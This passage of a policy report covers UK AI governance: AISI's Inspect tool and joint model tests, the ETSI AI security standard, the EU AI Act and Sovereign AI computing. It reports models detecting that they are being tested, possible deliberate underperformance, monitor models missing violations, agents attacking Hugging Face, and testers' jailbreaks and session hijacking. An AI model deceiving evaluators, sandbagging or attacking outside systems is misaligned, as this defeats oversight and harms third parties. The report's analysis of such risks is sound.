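AISI has had more success in sharing its tools. In May 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, which anyone may use or alter free of charge. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the questions and the correct answers or marking instructions. The solver controls how the model answers each question. It may simply pass the question to the model, or let the model write a program, run it and try again. The scorer marks the result by comparing it with the correct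 answer or having another model grade it. Inspect can also confine the model to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and it logs every message so that others can check what happened.

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model finds security flaws in short programs. The dataset contains 40 programs, each with one known flaw. The solver gives the model a program and lets it run the code in a sandbox, and the scorer checks whether the model named the right flaw. The model gets 26 right, or 65%. With only 40 programs, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or about 7.5 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 50% to 80%.

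The tester then changes the solver so that the model can read the programs but not run them, and its score on the same questions falls to 45%. Two governments could therefore test the same model with Inspect and report scores 20 points apart because one gave it better tools. A common standard would have to specify those settings as well as the software.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, had built its own software, Vivaria, but moved to Inspect. This is good evidence that Inspect is a de facto standard, since METR had an alternative and no obligation to switch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could also become the established tool for laboratories and assurance firms (companies that check AI systems for a fee), but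 only with sustained government support.

Inspect has spread as a way of running tests, but it does not determine which dangers a developer must test for or how bad a result must be before the developer should hold a model back.

### Testing with other governments

AISI's closest partner has been a body in the US Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Like AISI, it tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

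In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both had examined before its release. They shared findings but set their own tasks, and they came to different conclusions about the model's hacking ability. The US institute used 40 public challenges, of which the model solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model. The UK institute used 47 challenges, including 32 it had written privately. On challenges at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the new model scored 36%, against 29% for the best comparison model.

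The new model was slightly behind in the American tests and ahead in the British ones. The American gap was 13 challenges against 14, which could easily be chance. Both institutes could get round the model's safeguards in most cases, and that finding was probably more useful than either ranking to a government deciding whether to worry.

A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco that month. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have mainly used joint exercises to work out how to test AI models, as the table shows.

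| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights | Academic knowledge, several languages, and sticking to facts in a supplied text |
| Languages, 2025 | Singapore | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks |
| Agents, 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud) and UK (cybersecurity) | Open-weight and closed models | Jobs in which the model uses software tools over several steps |

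In the language exercise, testers found that safeguards worked better in some languages and against some kinds of harm than others. How often automated graders agreed with human reviewers also varied by language. This is a serious problem for setting a world standard from London, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu, and an automated grader that works well in English may not detect the unsafe answer.

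Participants in the agent exercise said they were more interested in the methods than in the scores. Testing an agent involves many more choices than marking an answer does. Testers must decide, for example, which tools the agent has and how long it may work, and each choice can change the result.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name dropped "safety" and described a narrower purpose, the science of measuring what models can do. This narrower purpose probably made it easier to keep governments with different views on regulation in the network, because they can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on what to do about the result. It also made the network less likely to produce a full safety standard, which would set a level of risk that members would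 refuse to accept.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations like AISI, many of which had British help. AISI's standards have therefore been widely adopted, if "standard" means a type of organisation and a set of tools.

### From "safety" to "security"

Britain had renamed its institute ten months before the network changed its name. Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and explained it to Parliament ten days later. He wanted the institute to concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and was instructed to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

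The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The founding paper of 2023 had made harm to society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy, one of the four areas for testing. Kyle said his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI.

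AISI's focus changed less than its new name might suggest. Loss of control stayed within its remit, and Kyle wrote in his letter that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI also kept studying persuasion, which the founding paper had classed as a harm to society, and later published large experiments on it in *Science*.

A good argument for specialising is that universities and charities can test for bias without secret information, but few of them can assess weapon risks. However, it disadvantages the rest of government, because the state's strongest testing team no longer works on bias. An office that uses a model to sort benefit claims is far more likely to treat disabled claimants unfairly than to help someone build a weapon. If departments copied AISI's tests into their contracts, they would leave out one of the risks that matter most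 to them.

### What changed after the tests

Developers have fixed products after government testers found faults. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. By combining them with a method for hijacking the agent, the testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its biological safeguards, some of which led to engineering changes.

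Anthropic reported a larger change in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). After testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests, the company restructured part of its safeguards instead of blocking that one method. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

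Companies wrote the two detailed accounts and had a strong incentive to choose cases that ended well, but the accounts are specific enough to show that outside testing improved real products. Neither account shows AISI delaying or stopping a release, which would be a much harder test of its influence.

The most visible effect of an AISI result so far has been on government advice. In April 2026 Anthropic released its new Mythos model only to selected users, including AISI. The technology secretary and security minister then warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models could do hacking work that had once needed rare expertise. According to Wiggin's *cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*, they based the warning partly on AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any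 earlier model.

Anthropic had decided on its own to restrict Mythos, so AISI cannot take credit for that. But because of AISI, ministers did not have to rely on the company's description of its own product, which might have been meant to advertise or to reassure. The founding paper gave the institute this job when it set out the aim of minimising surprise, and AISI seems to have done it well here.

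### A month without the newest model

Five months later AISI lost access to one of the models it most wanted to test. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 9 September 2026) reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The company said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

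It emerged on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Politico). A senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and justified the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies".

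On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's model. At least 32 days passed between the first news that AISI had no access and the reversal, which is a long time when a new version can appear every two or three months.

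Anthropic appears to have followed its own government's request, and British ministers restored access by negotiating with Washington, so the companies' goodwill was not the main problem. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

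In practice, AISI regained access and tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November. The institute survived its first serious loss of cooperation through diplomacy, but the next American official may be less accommodating.

Parliament could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it in the UK. Such a law might work against a company that was reluctant to spend time on testing, but it would do less to settle a dispute between governments. It would have had little force over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain, and it would have left the company choosing between a British legal duty and an American request.

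As a fallback, AISI can download and test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If AISI were shut out of closed models completely, it would still have a fair idea of what attackers could do with freely available ones, but it could no longer warn ministers about the newest closed models in advance, which was the main reason for creating it.

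### Models that suspect a test

Even with full access, testers would face a newer problem, which is that a model may behave differently in a test than it would elsewhere. This would invalidate alignment evaluations, which measure how a model chooses to behave, for example whether it breaks rules when nobody seems to be watching. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

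A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. To check, testers have to establish what it would have done without that suspicion, but the model was suspicious in almost every run, which leaves few others for comparison. The problem is smaller for tests of ability, because suspicion does not help a model break into a network. The model could still do badly on purpose, so good performance is more informative than failure.

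ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's summary of a letter from AISI to the Prime Minister, gives a similar figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model recognised that it was in a test in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them.

The blog also reports that when AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to check another model's behaviour, Astra missed 19% of the known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the explanations made bad behaviour look reasonable. The result is a problem for developers who use one model to supervise another. On Anthropic's internal platform, according to the blog, automatic monitoring flagged about 100,000 records, of which people looked at about 50.

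Testing before release also begins too late for some risks. According to ai-monitor, developers use their strongest models internally for months before outside officials see them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated during an internal evaluation, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. A test shortly before launch would not have prevented this, because the harm arose during the developer's own research.

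### The letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's directors wrote the letter, dated 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read passages from it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and one of the MPs present published a transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them.

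The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a finding of "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, says that if AI speeds up research enough, testing could fail to keep up with what new models can do. It also notes that progress might slow and that people still set research priorities.

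Public bodies rarely admit so plainly that their own methods may not be good enough. The admission is evidence against the view that AISI has already set a lasting standard. It is also a sign of AISI's independence, because a department eager to promote AI would have preferred a less alarming letter.

Burnham answered with four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. People should be able to control AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how developers manage risk. The technology should benefit people, and the most powerful tools should be kept away from those who would misuse them.

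In his speech of 12 October, Narayan said that the AI Security Institute (AISI) would take "a significant role" in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. AISI published its first proposals that afternoon in *Towards technical best practice*, which argues that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model, and that several existing practices have fallen behind. AISI wants to develop better practices with industry that could later inform formal standards, and it states that it does not seek to impose requirements.

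This is a sensible next step, but it came three years after the taskforce promised to help set a standard, and its successor was still publishing an initial view of where new practices were needed. The delay is partly because AI has changed so quickly. A detailed rule written in 2023 would have dealt with chatbots and missed agents that work for days.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Private organisations have obtained access that AISI's pre-release tests do not provide. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. In November OpenAI agreed to embed assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each assessing its own agreed subject.

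An evaluator inside the company can examine models the company may never release and see how staff respond to warnings. That addresses the weakness exposed in July better than more tests on a finished product would. It is less clear whether AISI deserves credit for the spread of the practice. METR, under an earlier name, tested GPT-4 before the British taskforce existed, so outside evaluation did not begin with government.

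The comparison with bank examiners makes the companies look more closely supervised than they are. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot dismiss them, but METR's position depends on Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted "a lot of the evidence" in an evaluator's report on how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham did not dispute this, and said people in the laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed.

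Some redactions are legitimate, because a report may contain trade secrets or instructions for getting round a safeguard. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction is necessary or just hides something embarrassing. A government evaluator with security clearance could read the full text and tell Parliament whether the published version was fair. AISI has the staff to do this, and the companies could agree to it now without a new law. If they refused, that would show ministers what legislation would need to require.

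## From a British code of practice to a European standard for AI security

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for protecting AI systems from attack, and that December European standards bodies adopted a version of it as a formal standard. The code came from the science department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on computer security. *A world first* (2026), an article by ETSI, which published the standard, credits both and does not mention the AI Security Institute.

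### Three versions of one text

The work began in November 2023, when the NCSC published guidelines for building secure AI systems. Hall, a science department official, explains in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that the NCSC wrote them with CISA, an American cyber security agency. Nineteen international partners endorsed them. The department then drafted a code and invited comments from May to August 2024. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents supported the plan, and at least 83% supported each principle. People who answer a consultation on AI security mostly care about it already, so these figures are weak evidence of support in the wider industry. But after the consultation, the department could bring ETSI, a European standards body for telecoms and computing, a text that specialists had already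 examined.

| Version | Date | Drafted by | Approved by | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice | 31 January 2025 | Science department and NCSC | UK government | – |
| ETSI TS 104 223, a technical specification | April 2025 | ETSI's committee on securing AI | The same committee | Drops wording specific to Britain; links roles to the EU's AI Act; covers firms that only maintain a system; lists 21 outside documents as necessary |
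| ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard | 8 December 2025 | The same committee | National standards organisations | Makes the outside documents optional; points to a guide on checking compliance |

The most useful change was probably to the status of outside documents. The April version listed publications by Google, Amazon and OpenAI, among others, as "necessary for the application" of the specification, so a firm that wanted to comply might have had to work through its competitors' guidance. The December version listed these publications as background reading.

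The final standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), kept the 13 principles and nearly all of the British wording, including some oddities. It still refers to itself in one place as "the voluntary Code". All three versions define "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, presumably a slip for "indirectly affected".

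The British government promised to update its own code to match ETSI's text. In January, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported that the update would come soon, but in May the government's page for the code still listed none.

### How ETSI makes a standard

At least four ETSI members must support a proposal for a new standard, and the relevant committee must agree to take it on. Representatives of the members then write the draft, led by a "rapporteur". ETSI has more than 900 members from 62 countries, including companies, universities and governments (ETSI, 2025). Members can join almost any committee, so an American cloud company can help write a European standard. Members who bring a finished draft have an advantage over those who only comment.

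Approval depends on the type of document, as ETSI's *Standards making process* explains. A technical specification needs only the committee's approval, which helps to explain how ETSI could publish one within three months of the British code. For a European standard, countries vote through their national standards organisations, such as the British Standards Institution. Each organisation consults people in its country and then casts a vote, whose weight ETSI's members have agreed in advance. A draft passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes cast are in favour.

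The vote on EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. The published standard gives these dates but not how each country voted. ETSI's rules require another vote if the committee changes a draft in response to technical comments. Since ETSI dates the standard's adoption to the day the vote closed, the national organisations probably approved the September draft without changes.

Britain had a vote on the standard because ETSI's own members had proposed it. When the EU requests a standard to support a law, only the standards bodies of EU member states give the final approval. This route allowed the British text to become a European standard but did not give it a role in EU law.

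National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the new standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, according to EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). These deadlines bind standards bodies and do not require companies to comply with the standard.

A company needs some other reason to follow a voluntary standard, most likely that a customer demands it. Hall suggests that organisations cite EN 304 223 in their purchasing rules and use it to produce evidence for audits. The standard also puts pressure on suppliers, because a firm that uses an outside AI provider must investigate that provider and should check that it follows the standard. If a bank adopts the standard, it will question the company that sells it a chatbot, which will then have to question the developer of the underlying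 model. The pressure may stop there, since a leading developer can tell a small customer to accept its usual terms or go elsewhere, although it would find it harder to turn away a government or a large company.

### What a developer has to do

The 13 principles contain 72 provisions. Of these, 49 include at least one "shall", which marks a requirement for anyone claiming to comply. The other 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation.

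One requirement concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect training data. Developers must document where their public training data came from, how they obtained it and how they use it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 40 million web pages and later learns that attackers controlled one website for two weeks in March. If it recorded the address and date of every page, it can quickly find the suspect ones and decide whether to retrain the model, but it may never find them if it recorded only that it had used a public collection of web pages. The standard recommends recording addresses and dates but does not require it, so a developer could comply with a much less useful record.

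Developers and operators must also give an AI system only the permissions it needs in the other systems it connects to, and must assess the risk of granting them. An AI assistant that arranges meetings, for example, needs access to calendars but not to payroll records. This is a defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. The assistant may still follow the hidden instructions, but it can't leak payroll records without access to them.

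Developers who share parts of a model must also publish a cryptographic hash of each part. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it is practically impossible to alter the file without changing the code. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can compute the hash and compare it with the developer's. If they match, the hospital has the file that the developer released, though this does not show that the file is safe.

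The provisions on testing are less exact. Developers must put every model they release through a security assessment, but the standard does not specify a test or a pass mark. It recommends, but does not require, independent testers and new tests after a major update. A firm could therefore comply by testing its own model once, using a method it chose. ETSI's separate guide on checking compliance, TS 104 216, will have to be much more specific if buyers are to compare suppliers' claims.

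### What the standard leaves out

EN 304 223 covers protecting AI systems from attackers, but largely does not cover the harm that a well-protected system could do. A developer could meet all 72 provisions with a model that gives effective instructions for making a nerve agent, because none of them requires a test for dangerous capabilities. The standard also does not require developers to find out whether a model deceives its operators or resists their control, and it has no provisions on bias.

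Some of the standard's security measures, such as tight permissions, activity logs and isolated development environments, would limit the damage from a misbehaving model as well as from a hacker. They might have hindered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But a developer that expects only outside attackers may not watch for a model trying to escape, and four of the standard's five provisions on human oversight are only recommendations.

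Ministers left these subjects out deliberately. In a statement to the UK Parliament about the code, the government said that "highly targeted legislation" would deal with the most powerful AI systems and strengthen the institute that tests them. That legislation was still only a promise in October 2026.

Security was also easier to agree on. Developers and the governments that use their models all want to prevent those models from being stolen. They are much less likely to agree on how dangerous a model can be before its developer must withhold it.

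### The European Union's route

The EU has tried to cover more of these risks and to support its technical documents with law. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, imposes duties on developers of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. It also covers what it calls general-purpose AI models, which are mostly foundation models. The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice for general-purpose models and to harmonised standards, European standards written at the Commission's request to support a law.

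The code appeared in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and covers risks missing from the British text, including help with weapons and loss of human control. The drafting was late and contentious. Shortly before the code's publication, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that two campaign groups had complained that consultancies hired to help with the drafting had conflicts of interest.

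Companies that had signed by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, so Meta must still comply and find another way to show that it does.

Signing the code does not guarantee that a company has met those duties. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that only harmonised standards bring a "presumption of conformity". Under this presumption, the law treats a company that follows the standard as having met the corresponding legal requirements.

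To create that presumption, the Commission sends a formal request to a European standards body, and a committee there writes the standard. The Commission then checks whether the standard satisfies the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were following the AI committee's work. They could advise the committee's members but had no vote and took no part in drafting.

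The standards for high-risk AI have been slow to arrive. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the other two recognised European standards bodies, which missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were not ready. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as machinery from August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU had "only bought (itself) more time" and left the Act's excessive demands in place.

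CEN and CENELEC published the first harmonised standard for the Act in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and checks its own work. The other standards were still in development, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

Outsiders also find it hard to see who writes these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominated the work and asked for the affiliations of the experts involved. The Commission replied that it did not have documents showing them. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable because a company can use these standards to show that it has obeyed the law, and the public should be able to find out whether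 that company's employees helped write them.

EN 304 223 does not bring the same legal benefit. ETSI has compared the standard's provisions with the AI Act and says they can support the Act's cyber security rules. But the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, and Estonia's standards body lists no EU law in connection with the standard. A developer that met every provision would still have to show separately that it complied with the Act.

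### Whose standards spread

One explanation for the spread of some standards is that companies follow the rules of markets they cannot afford to leave. If complying costs £50 million a year, a company will probably stay in a market that earns it £500 million and may leave one that earns it £30 million. Once it complies, it may sell the same version everywhere because maintaining two would cost more. This is called the Brussels effect, after the EU rules that have spread this way. The effect should be strong for rules about training, because training a separate model for European users would cost a developer much more than switching off a feature for them.

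On this view, Britain's technical skill matters much less than the size of its market and its willingness to legislate. Companies signed the EU's code knowing that legal duties were about to apply, which supports this view. By contrast, ETSI's article of May 2026 names many organisations that helped write EN 304 223 but no company that has adopted it.

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, gave more weight to expertise. She argued that safety institutes were well placed to help write international standards because they combined technical knowledge with the authority of government. She considered three groups of countries that might do this:

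- The signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI by ten mostly rich countries and the EU, could work quickly and might agree on safety thresholds for frontier models. Other countries might not accept the results.
- The United States and China could agree on basic procedures, such as how to respond to incidents, if they overcame their mutual suspicion.
- The AI committee of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC had 39 participating members and the broadest legitimacy, but it worked slowly and usually revised its standards only every five years.

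Fort thought standards from the first group might spread to other countries through an "AISI effect", especially if its members made them binding. By adding this condition, Fort conceded a good deal to those who think law matters most.

Since then, the institutes' network has worked only on testing methods, and Britain's institute has only begun to propose best practice. Fort had warned that most institutes, including the British one, would need a wider mandate and more staff to set standards. Cyber security agencies came closer to her plan, although they worked on a narrower subject. Friendly governments agreed on guidelines in 2023, Britain turned them into detailed provisions, and an established standards body adopted the result.

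That history supports the rival explanation that whoever writes the first usable text shapes what comes later. The British code became a European standard in just over ten months, while the EU waited more than three years for its first harmonised standard on AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU. Harmonised standards have legal consequences, so companies have more reason to fight over them, and the British text had been through a consultation before ETSI received it. But even with a huge market and a law in force, the EU had to postpone its rules because it lacked the technical documents to go with them.

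The two explanations are compatible. A company's decision to comply probably depends mostly on laws and customers, while the people who write the first draft strongly influence what compliance involves. Even a probable drafting mistake in the British code remained after review by a committee and a vote by national standards bodies.

The British government supplied the draft but has so far done little to make companies follow it. It could start by requiring EN 304 223 in its own AI contracts, as it already requires Cyber Essentials in some others. It would first have to decide which of the 23 recommendations to make compulsory. Independent testing and retesting after major updates would be sensible choices, because a department needs evidence about the version it is using. The government would have to add its own requirements to protect against dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour.

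## UK Sovereign AI: public computers, investments and first contracts

On 2 December 2026 the UK government announced the first two contracts under a scheme that makes it an early customer for British AI companies. In April 2023 ministers expected the first AI pilots in public services within six months, so this part of the plan arrived about three years late. The contracts come from Sovereign AI, a government unit that also buys shares in start-ups and gives them time on public supercomputers. The unit has taken up infrastructure and procurement, the two aims the Foundation Model Taskforce dropped when it turned to safety.

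### Supercomputers promised, cancelled and revived

The £900 million set aside for computing in 2023 was for an exascale computer and for AI machines. The exascale computer was mainly for high-precision calculations, such as modelling the climate or the flow of air over a wing. AI mostly uses low-precision arithmetic, which is faster because each number has fewer digits, so the speeds quoted for the two kinds of machine are not comparable. Isambard-AI, a public AI supercomputer in Bristol, can make about 21 billion billion low-precision calculations a second, but it reached only about a fifth of exascale speed in the standard high-precision test.

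In October 2023 the government chose the University of Edinburgh to host the exascale machine. It also put £300 million into the AI Research Resource, including £225 million for Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips.

In August 2024 the new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, made up of £800 million for the exascale machine and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource. It said its Conservative predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. Isambard-AI went ahead because it was already funded. In June 2025, ministers changed course and promised £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh.

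The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the cancelled machine, though the new computer may be able to use it. The delay probably did more harm. In June 2026, nearly two years after the cancellation, the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* still described the tender for the Edinburgh machine as coming "soon". Until it opens, scientists have to rely on ARCHER2, the older Edinburgh computer it will replace. The same money will buy better chips after the wait, which offsets part of the loss. But companies deciding where to put their research staff will have noticed that Britain can cancel promised computing power after an election.

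The government now aims to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. The largest step is a new national AI supercomputer, due that year. It will cost £750 million, the same as the separate Edinburgh machine.

In the meantime, the state plans to rent computing power. In February 2026 the science department, DSIT, published a notice of a planned cloud computing contract for the AI Research Resource, worth an estimated £250 million including VAT and running until March 2029. One supplier would manage the work and hire several cloud companies to do it. Renting fits the lesson of the vaccine programme, in which existing factories were more useful than new ones. But the largest cloud companies are American, so part of Britain's public computing may run on machines that foreign firms control.

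### Who gets computing time

Academic researchers apply to the AI Research Resource in rounds. For a round on AI for science that closed in December 2025, the UK government asked independent scientists and computing specialists to judge each project's ambition and ethics, and whether it needed more chips than the applicants already had.

Start-ups have a separate route to computing time through Sovereign AI. In September 2026, Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* listed four tests: the company's importance to British capability, its growth prospects, the quality of its research and its need for large-scale computing. Each successful start-up could receive up to 1 million GPU-hours free.

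One million GPU-hours is equivalent to running all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's GPUs for about 184 hours, or nearly eight days. The gift is worth about $2 million at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to price its training. AI Singapore needed less than a tenth as many hours to adapt its 70-billion-parameter model, while DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took almost 3 million, though on different chips. A start-up could therefore use the gift to adapt an open-weight model or test a new design, but not to train a frontier model.

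Even the whole of Isambard-AI is small by the standards of leading developers, which use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once. If every chip worked all year, the machine would supply about 48 million GPU-hours, and 48 start-ups with full allocations would use all of it. In June 2026 the government said it was doubling the share for firms backed by the Sovereign AI fund. University researchers may therefore have to wait longer, at least until the rented capacity arrives.

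### The £1.1 billion plan for chips

The new AI supercomputer is the largest item in the AI Hardware Plan, which Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced on 8 June 2026. The plan deals mainly with chips, although SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* calls it a plan for AI sovereignty.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer | £750 million, including £400 million for new kinds of chip |
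| Design and testing of new chips by British companies | £120 million |
| Training for engineers and chip designers | £45 million |
| Research on secure hardware | £18 million |
| Investment fund run by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley firm | Up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank |

These items come to about £1.1 billion only with the bank's £150 million, which is an investment that the bank hopes to get back.

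The government will spend £150 million of the chip money through an advance market commitment, under which it publishes a technical specification for a chip that nobody yet sells and binds itself to buy chips that meet it. The chips will run trained AI models and will go into the AI Research Resource.

This promise to buy chips is the British AI policy closest to the Vaccine Taskforce's advance purchases. But the Vaccine Taskforce paid part of the price up front, whereas a chip company gets the order only if it meets the specification. This protects taxpayers, but it is less useful to a company that cannot afford to make its first chip. The £120 million for design and testing should help such companies.

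The commitment was smaller when the government first announced it in November 2025, at up to £100 million, Computer Weekly reported. Sue Daley of techUK, which represents technology companies, warned that such promises needed careful design "to avoid unintentionally distorting competition", according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. The specification could distort competition if officials wrote it around the strengths of one British design, because they would have chosen the winner before anyone could bid. They could avoid this by specifying speed, cost and energy use on a set of real tasks and leaving the design to bidders.

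### How the fund chooses companies

The Sovereign AI unit opened in April 2026 with £500 million. UKTN (2026) described it as a venture capital fund inside government, which buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few will become very valuable. It usually invests £1 million to £10 million in each, so the original £500 million would be enough for at least 50 companies.

In *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), Sovereign AI says it wants to concentrate on fields where British companies could become indispensable to others, which it calls a "sovereign edge", rather than try to make everything at home. The idea is that a country has more bargaining power if its suppliers also depend on it. The Netherlands has this kind of edge in ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Even so, American pressure led the Dutch government to restrict what ASML could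 sell to China, so being indispensable does not guarantee independence.

Sovereign AI now lists six priorities: computing, foundation models, health, scientific discovery, AI safety and assurance, and physical AI such as robotics. In foundation models, it is looking for new designs that do not need an enormous budget, which is realistic because its largest investment would cover only a small fraction of the cost of a leading model.

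The fund invests alongside private investors on market terms. It has delegated authority so that it can make decisions as quickly as a private fund. Ministers promised the 2023 taskforce similar freedom, but it ended up under ordinary Treasury controls.

Having private investors in each deal makes it harder for officials to keep a hopeless company alive for political reasons. But the companies that attract private investors need public money least. By the unit's figures, British AI companies raised $7.9 billion in venture funding in the previous year, about 12 times the size of the original fund. Some of the unit's investments will probably replace money that a company could have found elsewhere.

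UK Sovereign AI's better argument is that it offers things private investors cannot. Besides free computing, it promises to pay for a company's first ten visas for research staff and to get each one granted within a working day. It also funds resources that several companies can share. The UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* offered £9 million for datasets and automated laboratories in its first round, and could grow to £160 million over four years.

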